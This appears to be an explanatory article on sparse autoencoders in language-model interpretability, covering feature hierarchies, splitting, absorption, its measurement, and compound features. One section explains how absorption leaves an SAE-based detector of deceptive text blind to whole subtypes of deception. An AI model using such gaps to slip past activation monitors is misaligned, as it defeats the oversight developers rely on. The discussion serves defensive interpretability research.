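# Building feature hierarchy into sparse autoencoders

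## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of a feature hierarchy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal state of a larger network using only a few of its many units at a time. Researchers train SAEs on language models because the raw internal state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, while an SAE unit often responds to something a person can name, such as a monument, a script or a kind of punctuation. The usual training objective treats these units as an unordered set, but the things they respond to often form a hierarchy, since every corgi is a dog and every comma is a punctuation mark. Some newer methods aim to build this hierarchy into the SAE.

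### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, d is 2,048. Those 2,048 numbers must hold whatever the model has computed about a word at a given layer. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the activation with that token's stored unembedding vector, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

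The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, a wording that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces to Elhage and colleagues. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents. The classic example is from older word embeddings, where king minus queen is close to man minus woman, as if one "male to female" vector linked both pairs. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features. It is probably false, because language models place the days of the week around a circle and some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version covers only some features. It has plenty of support but is hard to test, because the results depend heavily on which feature researchers look for. For example, linear classifiers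 trained on the activations of a network that plays Othello could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but reached 99% when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours".

A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably represents far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises, is that networks use almost-orthogonal directions instead, which causes some interference between features. The inner product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, about 0.02 for n = 2,048, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with n. The interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Sparsity is of interest because, if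 an activation is the sum of a few directions from a very long list, an algorithm that looks for a few directions has some chance of finding the right ones.

### How an SAE works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, in the notation of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, they compute

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

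x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder produces m non-negative numbers, one for each learned unit, or latent. The number m is the dictionary size and normally exceeds d by a wide margin. The function σ sets most of the m numbers to zero. Latent i is active, or fires, when f_i(x) > 0, and it then adds its own decoder direction v_i to the output, scaled by f_i(x). The reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions:

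x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) v_1 + … + f_m(x) v_m

Training adjusts the weights to minimise, over a large collection of activations,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ R(f(x))

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, R is a penalty on activity and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Many versions add a small auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. For a sense of scale, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, trained on one billion activations from layer 20 of the model Gemma 2-2B. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. An SAE with an L0 of 40 spends 40 directions on an average token, however large its dictionary.

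SAEs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low. The L1 method uses a ReLU for σ, which sets negative values to zero, and takes the sum of the activations as the penalty R, so a latent has to reduce the error by enough to offset the penalty it adds. TopK SAEs have no penalty and instead keep the K largest values on each input, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs keep the B × K largest values across a batch of B inputs, so one input can use more latents than another while the average stays at K. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide selection. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero, and penalise the number of active latents directly. That number has no useful gradient, so training relies on an approximation called a straight-through estimator.

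None of these formulas marks one latent as more general than another. Reordering the latents together with their weights does not change the loss.

### Parents, children and activation coverage

A parent feature is a general feature, and a child feature is a more specific one that implies it. "Dog" is a parent of "corgi", and "punctuation mark" is a parent of "comma". The implication runs in one direction only, and a pair of latents that matched the two features would show the same asymmetry: the parent would fire wherever the child fires, and in other places too. Activation coverage measures how nearly this holds. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, write the condition for a candidate parent p and child c as

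(number of inputs where f_p(x) > 0 and f_c(x) > 0) / (number of inputs where f_c(x) > 0) > τ

with a threshold τ that the researcher picks. Suppose a "corgi" latent fires on 200 tokens and a "dog" latent fires on 190 of those and on 5,000 tokens in all. The coverage of corgi by dog is 190/200, or 0.95. In the other direction it is 190/5,000, or about 0.04, so the measure also picks out which of the two is the parent.

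High coverage does not establish that two latents are parent and child, because a latent that fires often enough can cover latents unrelated to it. Cao and colleagues found a latent in their SAE that fired on 20% of test tokens and had perfect coverage over most of the interpretable latents, although they could not identify a meaning for it. Low coverage does not rule out a hierarchy either, because coverage compares latents rather than the model's features. If the dog latent has stopped firing on corgis, the score falls even though the features in the model are still nested. Coverage is therefore best used to find candidate parent-child pairs.

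### The geometry of parent and child

If features are directions, a hierarchy of features should have some geometric form. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what it would be. Earlier theory represented a concept as the difference between two poles, such as male and female. "Animal" has no natural opposite, so they gave it a vector of its own, with a length as well as a direction. They required that moving an activation along a concept's vector change the probability of that concept and leave unrelated ones alone. On their theory the animal vector then has the same inner product with the unembedding vector of every animal word. A step from "animal" to "mammal" narrows down the kind of animal without making the thing more or less of an animal, so the step should have no component along the animal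 vector. In their conference slides, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) write the result as

animal ⊥ (mammal − animal)

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let dog = (1, 0) and let the part specific to corgis be (0, 1). Then corgi = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). The difference, corgi − dog = (0, 1), is orthogonal to dog, although corgi itself is not (its cosine with dog is about 0.71). A sibling such as greyhound could be (1, −1), whose specific part, (0, −1), is also orthogonal to dog but points in the opposite direction from the corgi part. This property, in which a child's distinguishing direction is orthogonal to its parent while siblings may overlap, is called conditional orthogonality. In a longer chain, such as organism, animal, mammal, each step is also orthogonal to the step before it.

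Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by "is a" relations. The published version (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) added LLaMA-3. The results fit the prediction well, but it is unclear how much a good fit proves.

Before measuring any angle, the method whitens the unembedding vectors, rescaling them to remove the correlations between their coordinates. This step can produce the orthogonality by itself. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the original code on categories of unrelated objects and on a random, untrained unembedding matrix, and the same orthogonality appeared. Words for joy also came out orthogonal to sadness, where one would expect a negative correlation. Suppose whitening has made the token vectors exactly orthogonal and of length 1,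 and let a category be the average of any three tokens, p = (a + b + c)/3. Then p · a = 1/3 and p · p = 1/3, so p · (a − p) = 0, and the "child" a satisfies the prediction even if the three tokens are unrelated. Gemma has more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors exactly orthogonal, but in 2,048 dimensions it can come close.

A control that gives each child a random parent does not settle the question either because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it differs from the true parents for a trivial reason. A random vector r is nearly orthogonal to the child c, so r · (c − r) is roughly −‖r‖².

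Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give better evidence that the hierarchy is reflected in a model's representations. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. From this alone, they predicted that the main axes of variation should separate broad branches first (plants from animals) and finer ones later (birds from fish). Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the prediction far better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. The co-occurrence model also reproduced the approximate orthogonality in Gemma between a parent concept's vector and the child-specific part of its child's vector. So the hierarchical arrangement looks real, but it need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

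SAE designers also apply this theory beyond what has been proved. The proofs cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, while SAEs usually read earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method handles only concepts that fit in a single token, which rules out "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. Designers mostly borrow the additive part of the theory. Muchane and colleagues describe "corgi" as "dog" plus "corgi given dog", and infer that an activation that encodes corgi must also encode dog. This is so far little more than a reasonable working assumption for the layers where SAEs usually operate.

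### Why a flat SAE is not neutral

An SAE can reconstruct the vector (1, 1) in two ways. It can activate a dog latent with direction (1, 0) and a latent for the corgi-specific part (0, 1), or it can activate a single latent with direction (1, 1). Both reconstructions are perfect, so which one the SAE learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning anything in the architecture or objective that makes some solutions likelier than others that fit the data equally well. In a standard SAE, the pressure for sparsity favours the single latent because it uses one active latent instead of two. This preference underlies feature splitting, in which specific latents replace a general one, and feature absorption, in which a general latent stops activating on cases that a specific one has taken over.

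*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that even an SAE without any built-in hierarchy imposes assumptions on the data. A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space in which it fires. For a latent to respond to one concept and nothing else, its receptive field has to match the region that the concept occupies, and the encoder limits which shapes are possible. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. In a TopK SAE, a latent's activation must also be among the K largest, which produces pyramid-shaped regions and suits concepts that differ in angle. Because K is the same for every input, TopK suits concepts that all need the same number of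 dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested each of these limits on artificial data. In a two-dimensional set of clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs each had a latent that picked out a linearly separable cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1, where F1 combines precision and recall), but neither had a latent that scored above 0.5 on a cluster that was not linearly separable. In a second test, five clusters occupied subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and the TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension. They also built SpaDE, an encoder that fires according to distance from learned prototypes, and it scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. But SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and they do not present it as the best choice for every case.

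These experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a child concept implies its parent, so the measured failures do not carry over directly to hierarchies. The argument about receptive fields does carry over, since it concerns the encoder and holds for any arrangement of concepts. The decoder adds another assumption because, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) observes, this kind of dictionary learning implicitly treats concepts as directions. A flat SAE therefore already favours some accounts of the model, and adding a hierarchy replaces one bias with another. The new bias may also be wrong, and an SAE that must produce parents and children will produce them whether or not the model has any.

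### Where a hierarchical bias can enter

Designers have four places to put one.

- The loss can demand a good reconstruction from a small group of latents alone as well as from the full dictionary, which pushes the small group towards general features. The Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues do this.
- The encoding procedure can select latents one after another, so that later latents work on whatever the earlier ones left unexplained.
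- A rule can forbid a latent to fire unless its parent fires. Muchane and colleagues attach a small SAE to each general latent and run it only when that latent is active.
- Links can join dictionaries of different sizes, so that a latent in the larger dictionary has a parent in the smaller one.

Some methods use more than one of these. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues, for instance, combines a firing rule with a loss that scores the reconstruction at every level of the tree.

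## How the sparsity objective distorts nested features

The usual training loss has no term for how general a latent is. Researchers see one consequence when they train SAEs of several sizes on the same activations and compare the latents.

### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. The smallest SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits, and it seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern called feature splitting.

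The new latents picked out real distinctions. One of the three base64 latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fired on strings that decoded to readable text, a pattern the researchers didn't recognize at first. The split also matched differences in what the model predicts. The digit latent gave much less weight to another digit coming next, probably because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of generic words such as "denominator", while a latent in a larger dictionary for "the" in machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

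Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of very specific features, and that a small dictionary gives a summary of them. On this view splitting is fairly harmless, since a researcher can choose a dictionary size to suit the level of detail they want. But someone who wants both levels at once has a problem. The 4,096-latent SAE has no latent for base64 in general, and nothing in it links the three specific ones. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes does not reliably supply the link either, because Bricken and colleagues found a structure "more complex than a tree", in which latents at one size both split and merge to form the latents at the next. (Whether general latents come back in very large dictionaries is a separate question.)

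After a clean split, the specific latents together still cover all the cases of the parent feature, and a researcher who finds them all can combine them. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the parent latent remains and seems to represent the whole feature, even though it fails to fire on some cases.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let a and b be orthogonal directions of length 1, where a is the parent feature and b is the part specific to the child. Suppose 30% of inputs contain a alone, 20% contain both a and b, and the rest contain neither. An SAE with two latents can represent these inputs with either one latent for a and one for b, or one latent for "a without b" and one for "a plus b".

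| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, a and b separate | Active latents, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| neither | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Average (L0) | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, but the one with absorption has the lower L0. It activates only one latent for each non-zero input, which is the minimum possible. An ordinary encoder can implement this solution. One latent has encoder weights a − b and a ReLU, so it outputs 1 on the input a and 0 on a + b, and fires only when the child is absent. The other latent has encoder weights b and decoder direction a + b.

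Absorption has a smaller advantage under the L1 penalty. L1 SAEs normally keep every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations smaller and the decoder vectors longer. The direction a + b has length √2, so the SAE has to use (a + b)/√2 with an activation of √2. The average penalty is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × √2, or about 0.58, compared with 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70 for separate latents. Absorption therefore reduces the L1 penalty by 17% here, compared with 29% for L0.

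Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the effect its name, and the 2025 versions of their paper include a proof that the L1 penalty falls steadily along a path from separate latents to full absorption. The proof uses a number δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. The parent latent has encoder weights a − δb and decoder direction a, and the child latent has encoder weights b and decoder direction b + δa. On the input a + b the parent latent fires at strength 1 − δ, and the child latent supplies the missing δ of the parent direction, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average penalty is

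p_both (2 − δ) + p_alone

where p_both is the share of inputs with both features and p_alone the share with the parent alone. In the example it falls in a straight line from 0.7 to 0.5.

This version of the proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than 1. With the length fixed at 1, the penalty in the example becomes 0.3 + 0.2(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which still falls steadily, from 0.70 at δ = 0 to 0.62 at δ = 0.5 and 0.58 at δ = 1. Even an SAE that starts at the correct solution can therefore lower its L1 loss by drifting away from it. A penalty that counts active latents instead stays at 0.7 until δ reaches 1 and the parent latent switches off.

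Chanin and colleagues checked that training really goes this way. They built artificial data from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then changed one feature, which was present on 5% of inputs, so that it occurred only together with a commoner feature, present on 25%. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and the rarer one's latent took on a combined direction. The two unrelated latents did not change. The SAE had exactly one latent available per feature, so a shortage of room was not the cause. (In feature hedging, by contrast, a dictionary is too small and mixes correlated features into one latent.)

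The effect also occurs when the parent's strength varies or when the child sometimes appears without its parent. With some random variation in the parent's strength, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the child was present, and it did not fire when the parent's own strength dropped to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The weak firing is needed as a correction because a child latent with a fixed combined direction cannot adjust the strengths of parent and child separately. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

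TopK-style SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they also show absorption. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE limited to an average of two active latents per input. They trained the SAE on twelve features: a parent present on 40% of inputs, a child present on 60% of the inputs containing the parent, and ten others each present on 15% of inputs. The average input therefore contained 2.14 features, slightly more than the SAE could represent with one latent each. If the child's latent also encodes the parent, the parent's latent can stay off when the child is present. This lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, and the SAE can use the freed latents to reconstruct something else. Any method that limits the number of active latents should have the same problem, unless another part of its design counteracts it.

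### Measuring absorption in language models

Testing for absorption in a real SAE requires a feature whose true value anyone can check. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. "Starts with S" is a parent of "short", just as "dog" is a parent of "corgi", because every occurrence of "short" starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a probe, a linear classifier fitted to labelled examples, on the activations at the new word. They used the probe's direction as the reference for where the model stores the letter.

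The probes classified first letters better than every SAE tested from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. These SAEs had dictionary sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000, and most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched the probe. At low L0, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, so they seldom fired on words starting with other letters but missed many that started with their own. At high L0, the pattern reversed.

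In one SAE, at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting this latent to zero hurt the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The model had therefore kept the parent feature, "starts with S", on "short", but the SAE had moved it into the child's latent.

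To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues used a four-step procedure.

1. Find the main latents for each letter. The search starts with the latent that best predicts the letter and adds another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step stops ordinary splitting from counting as absorption. One SAE, for instance, had separate latents for lower-case and capital L, and both count as main latents.
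2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of setting each active latent to zero, using the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters.
4. Record an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

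The absorption rate is the number of recorded cases divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that a wide range of values would work as well, such as anything from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead.

They tested hundreds of public SAEs and some they trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption in every one. The rate rose with dictionary size and fell as L0 increased. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. The effect of L0 matches the worked example, since saving a latent matters more when the budget is tighter. Absorption probably rises with size because a larger dictionary has room for more latents devoted to single words, any of which can absorb a parent. Scale alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a clean hierarchy.

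The rate is likely an underestimate. The procedure misses partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be fully inactive, and cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and changing the activation at the original word has little effect.

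### The SAEBench version of the metric

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, revised the metric to cover later layers and partial absorption. Their version drops the step of setting latents to zero. It looks instead at how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. If p is the probe direction with length 1, latent i adds f_i(x) v_i · p. Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from other latents that add a positive amount. An input counts towards absorption if the probe classifies it correctly and M is less than x · p, the amount of the probe's direction in the original activation. Its score is then

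A / (A + M)

and every other input scores 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over all inputs that the probe classifies correctly. (In their charts Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus this score, so that higher is better.)

The earlier example shows how the two metrics differ. Suppose the probe finds the direction a exactly. With separate latents for a and b, M is 1 on every input that contains the parent, and the score is 0. With full absorption, an input a + b has M = 0 and A = 1, so it scores 1. Such inputs make up 20 of every 50 that contain the parent, so the overall score is 0.4. Halfway along the path, at δ = 0.5, an input a + b has M = 0.5 and A = 0.5, and the overall score is 0.2. Chanin and colleagues' original procedure would record no absorption at this halfway point, because the parent latent still fires.

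The revised score is less certain because a latent can add to the probe's direction without the model using that contribution, and only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. The score also depends on its settings. The settings Karvonen and colleagues list let any number of latents contribute to A, however weakly they align with the probe, so small accidental overlaps probably inflate the score a little. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, counts at most three absorbing latents and requires a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe. It separately reports "full absorption", where the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the probe's direction. *Feature Hedging* (2025) also reports an absorption fraction, which captures partial cases,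 alongside the benchmark's main absorption result. Absorption numbers from two papers are therefore comparable only if their settings match.

It is also unclear how noisy the absorption score is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the suite, left absorption out on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure, not general quality.

Still, the revised metric supports the original findings. Karvonen and colleagues trained and scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with L0 ranging from about 20 to 1,000. Absorption decreased as L0 increased, and it increased as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents in every type, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. These comparisons come mainly from Gemma-2-2B. Results on the smaller Pythia-160M looked substantially different, which they attribute to the fact that it handles concepts such as spelling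 less well. Raising L0 often makes latents harder for people to interpret, so they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### What gaps mean for a detector

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. This can reveal false alarms but not misses, because the latent doesn't fire on the inputs it misses. A developer who monitors a model with a latent that appears to fire on deceptive text could therefore fail to notice that it misses some deceptive text. In the worked example, the absorbed parent latent has perfect precision as a detector of the parent feature but misses 40% of the feature's occurrences.

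These misses fall on the subtypes that have latents of their own rather than at random, and the detector may miss a given subtype nearly every time it occurs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a letter latent that might fire on 95% of the words it should and fail on an arbitrary 5%. For a safety monitor with the same recall, it matters a great deal whether the missing 5% is spread thinly over all cases or includes every instance of one kind of deception. The developer can't tell which from the latent's label, and testing the latent on labelled examples would cover only the subtypes they thought to include.

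Absorption should also make interventions less reliable. Switching off a parent latent leaves the parent's direction in place wherever a child latent supplies it. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter the model gave for a word by setting the old letter's latent to zero and activating the new letter's latent. The edit succeeded completely for some words and had no effect for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

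A trained probe avoids the gaps in this task, but it needs labels for the feature, and SAEs are attractive because they need none. Researchers could also combine the parent latent with all the latents that have absorbed it, if they can find them. In the worked example, absorption puts −b in the parent latent's encoder but not in its decoder. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use such mismatches to detect absorption, or even to recover the hierarchy, though mismatches may have other causes. Activation coverage is less helpful here because absorption reduces it from 1 to 0 in the example.

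### When one parent direction replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a single parent direction replaces the children and the SAE loses the details that distinguish them. For example, the SAE might have a latent for fruit but none for apple, banana or pear. The paper credits Chanin and colleagues with documenting this collapse, but they documented something closer to the opposite. In their cases, the child latent survives and takes over the parent's direction, and the reconstruction can remain perfect. Here, "parent-only coding" refers to the outcome that *HiPACE* analyses.

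Zhang and colleagues ask when parent-only coding is the cheaper choice. Let v be the parent direction and r_1, r_2 and so on be the directions specific to each child, all orthogonal and of length 1. Child i has the direction v + α r_i, where α sets how much the children differ from their parent. An input on which k children are active is the sum of their directions:

x = k v + α (r_1 + … + r_k)

The cost of encoding it is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. With a latent for every child, the SAE uses k latents and makes no error, at a cost of λk. With only a parent latent, firing at strength k, it uses one latent and misses all the child-specific parts. These are orthogonal, so the squared error is α²k and the total cost is α²k + λ. Parent-only coding is cheaper when α²k + λ < λk, which rearranges to

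λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for k = 2 and 4α²/3 for k = 4. If α = 0.5, these are 0.5 and about 0.33, so a penalty of λ = 0.4 falls between them. At that penalty, giving two active children their own latents produces a lower loss (0.8) than using the parent latent alone (0.9). With four active children, using the parent alone produces the lower loss, 1.4 compared with 1.6 for separate latents.

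The formula gives no threshold for k = 1, where the loss is λ with the child's own latent and λ + α² with the parent's. Parent-only coding therefore never has the lower loss on a token that activates one child. This limits where the result applies, because siblings in a natural hierarchy are often mutually exclusive. A dog is rarely both a corgi and a greyhound, for example. The comparison also omits feature composition, in which each combination of children has its own latent. Such a latent would reconstruct the input exactly with a loss of λ, beating both options wherever the dictionary had room for it. Zhang and colleagues considered mixtures of a parent latent with some child-specific ones, and showed that no such mixture beats both pure options at the same penalty. For Matryoshka SAEs, they argue that the threshold drops to α², assuming the first latent converges to the parent direction.

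Their first test used artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α². For each combination, they generated 20,000 inputs and found the penalty at which parent-only coding gave the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. The formula, applied to the most common value of k, predicted this penalty to within 15% in all 30 cases, with a median error of 2.6%. This is limited evidence for the formula, because the test computed the losses of the same two options that the formula compares. It mainly confirms that one typical k can stand in for a whole distribution. Trained SAEs are a better test, and the prediction was close in 12 of 16 cases. The four failures all came from families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent together with child-specific ones.

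Zhang and colleagues ran a test on real activations from Pythia-160m, using public TopK SAEs and families of nouns from WordNet. They preregistered the measure and the criterion for success. For each family, they estimated the threshold from the spread of its members' activations, using the size of the family, K, in place of the number of active children. They then measured the share of the family's words that had the same strongest latent. Families with a higher threshold should collapse less readily, so the researchers predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the threshold and this share. Over 50 families at layer 6, the correlation was +0.41. A replication on a different part of the network gave +0.12 for Pythia-160m and +0.49 for the larger Pythia-410m.

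Zhang and colleagues attributed the positive correlations largely to family size. In a family of K words, some latent will be the strongest for at least one word, so the share has a baseline of about 1/K. Small families therefore get high scores by chance. They also get higher thresholds, because K/(K − 1) is larger when K is small. Removing the baseline brought the correlations close to zero but did not produce the predicted negative correlation.

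They then dropped this endpoint and developed another measure on the same 50 families. It compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's parent direction with how well they match its children on average. After controlling for family size, this gap correlated with the threshold at −0.681 in layer 6 and −0.933 in layer 11. They froze the procedure and applied it to new families, where the correlations were −0.605 in layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 in layer 11 (41 families). Families with randomly swapped children did not reproduce the result (p = 0.002).

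The holdout makes it unlikely that the new measure fitted the first 50 families by luck. It is weaker evidence for the threshold itself. Once the analysis controls for K, nearly all the remaining variation in the estimated threshold comes from α. The correlation therefore shows roughly that the gap is smaller in families whose members differ more from one another, which could be true without any trade-off between sparsity and error. At each layer, every family also came from an SAE with a fixed budget of active latents, so the test did not vary the sparsity penalty in the formula. The measure also had to change between layers. It defined the parent direction as the family's average at layer 6 and as its main axis of variation at layer 11, where the averaged version did no better than randomly assembled families (p = 0.108).

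Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding directions to its activations at layer 6. A family's parent direction raised the model's relative score for the parent category by a median of 0.0523, while random directions had almost no effect. A child's direction raised the score by the same amount, so the experiment shows that the family's directions affect the model's output but gives no evidence that the parent direction has a role of its own.

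## Why atomic and compound features are hard to tell apart

Splitting and absorption involve a parent and a child, where one feature implies the other. An SAE can also merge features that have no such relation, which is called feature composition. For example, some red things are square and some are not, yet an SAE may learn one latent for "red square" instead of separate latents for the colour and the shape. Most people would call "red" and "square" atomic and "red square" compound, but an SAE trains only on activation vectors, and the same vectors often fit both descriptions.

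### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose a model has directions for two colours and two shapes, all orthogonal and of length 1, and represents a coloured shape by adding its colour direction to its shape direction. Every input has exactly one colour and one shape. An SAE with four latents has two good solutions.

| Input | Active latents, atomic code | Active latents, compound code |
|---|---|---|
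| red + square | "red", "square" | "red square" |
| red + circle | "red", "circle" | "red circle" |
| blue + square | "blue", "square" | "blue square" |
| blue + circle | "blue", "circle" | "blue circle" |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |

Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly with four latents, so neither reconstruction error nor dictionary size favours either code. Sparsity favours the compound code, and so does the L1 penalty, because the compound code has a total activation of √2 (about 1.41) per input, compared with 2 for the atomic code. An ordinary encoder can implement the compound code. The "red square" latent needs encoder weights red + square and a bias of −1, which gives 1 on a red square and 0 on every other input.

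With ten colours and ten shapes, the atomic code needs 20 latents and the compound code needs 100. Training should favour the atomic code in an SAE with only 20 latents, because 20 compound latents would cover only 20 of the 100 combinations. In a larger SAE, compound latents can lower L0 even if there are too few to cover every combination. An SAE with 60 latents, for example, could have the 20 atomic ones and 40 compound ones, which would lower the average L0 from 2 to 1.6 if all combinations are equally common. Each further compound latent lowers L0 by another 0.01, so the incentive to merge features grows steadily with dictionary size.

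### Counting bits

L0 is the number of active latents, so it doesn't account for how many latents are available. Specifying one latent out of 100 takes more information than specifying one out of 20. A fairer comparison uses the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active, which is log₂ of the number of equally likely possibilities.

| Code | Possibilities | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
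| Any 2 of 20 atomic latents | 190 | 7.57 |
| One colour and one shape | 10 × 10 = 100 | 6.64 |
| One of 100 compound latents | 100 | 6.64 |

The atomic code looks worse at 7.57 bits only because it allows for 90 pairs that never occur, such as two colours at once. Grouping the latents into colours and shapes excludes those pairs and removes the atomic code's disadvantage.

The two codes tie at 6.64 bits only when colour and shape are independent. Suppose instead that each colour has its own most common shape, which it appears with half of the time, and that the other nine shapes are equally likely. The compound code can then give shorter names to the common combinations, which reduces its average length to 5.91 bits. The grouped atomic code still averages 6.64 bits. It could match the compound code if the name of each shape depended on the colour, but then nobody could read the shape without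 first reading the colour.

The compound code also needs 80 more decoder directions, but these only have to be stored once. If each direction has 768 numbers of 7 bits, the extra directions take about 430,000 bits. Saving 0.74 bits per input offsets that after roughly 580,000 inputs, and researchers train SAEs on hundreds of millions of tokens. So when colour and shape are correlated, the compound code uses fewer bits even by this fairer measure, which includes the decoder.

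### The description-length criterion

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turned this kind of counting into a rule for choosing between SAEs. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else, who receives the latent activations and a decoder. Among the SAEs that reach a given reconstruction error, the rule picks the one with the shortest message. If each activation has a precision of B bits and the dictionary has D latents, the length per token is at most about

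L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and B = 7, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and an L0 of 1. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but it multiplies the formula's two terms instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, still more than 1,405. The comparison somewhat favors the ordinary SAE, because that SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the two extremes are exact.

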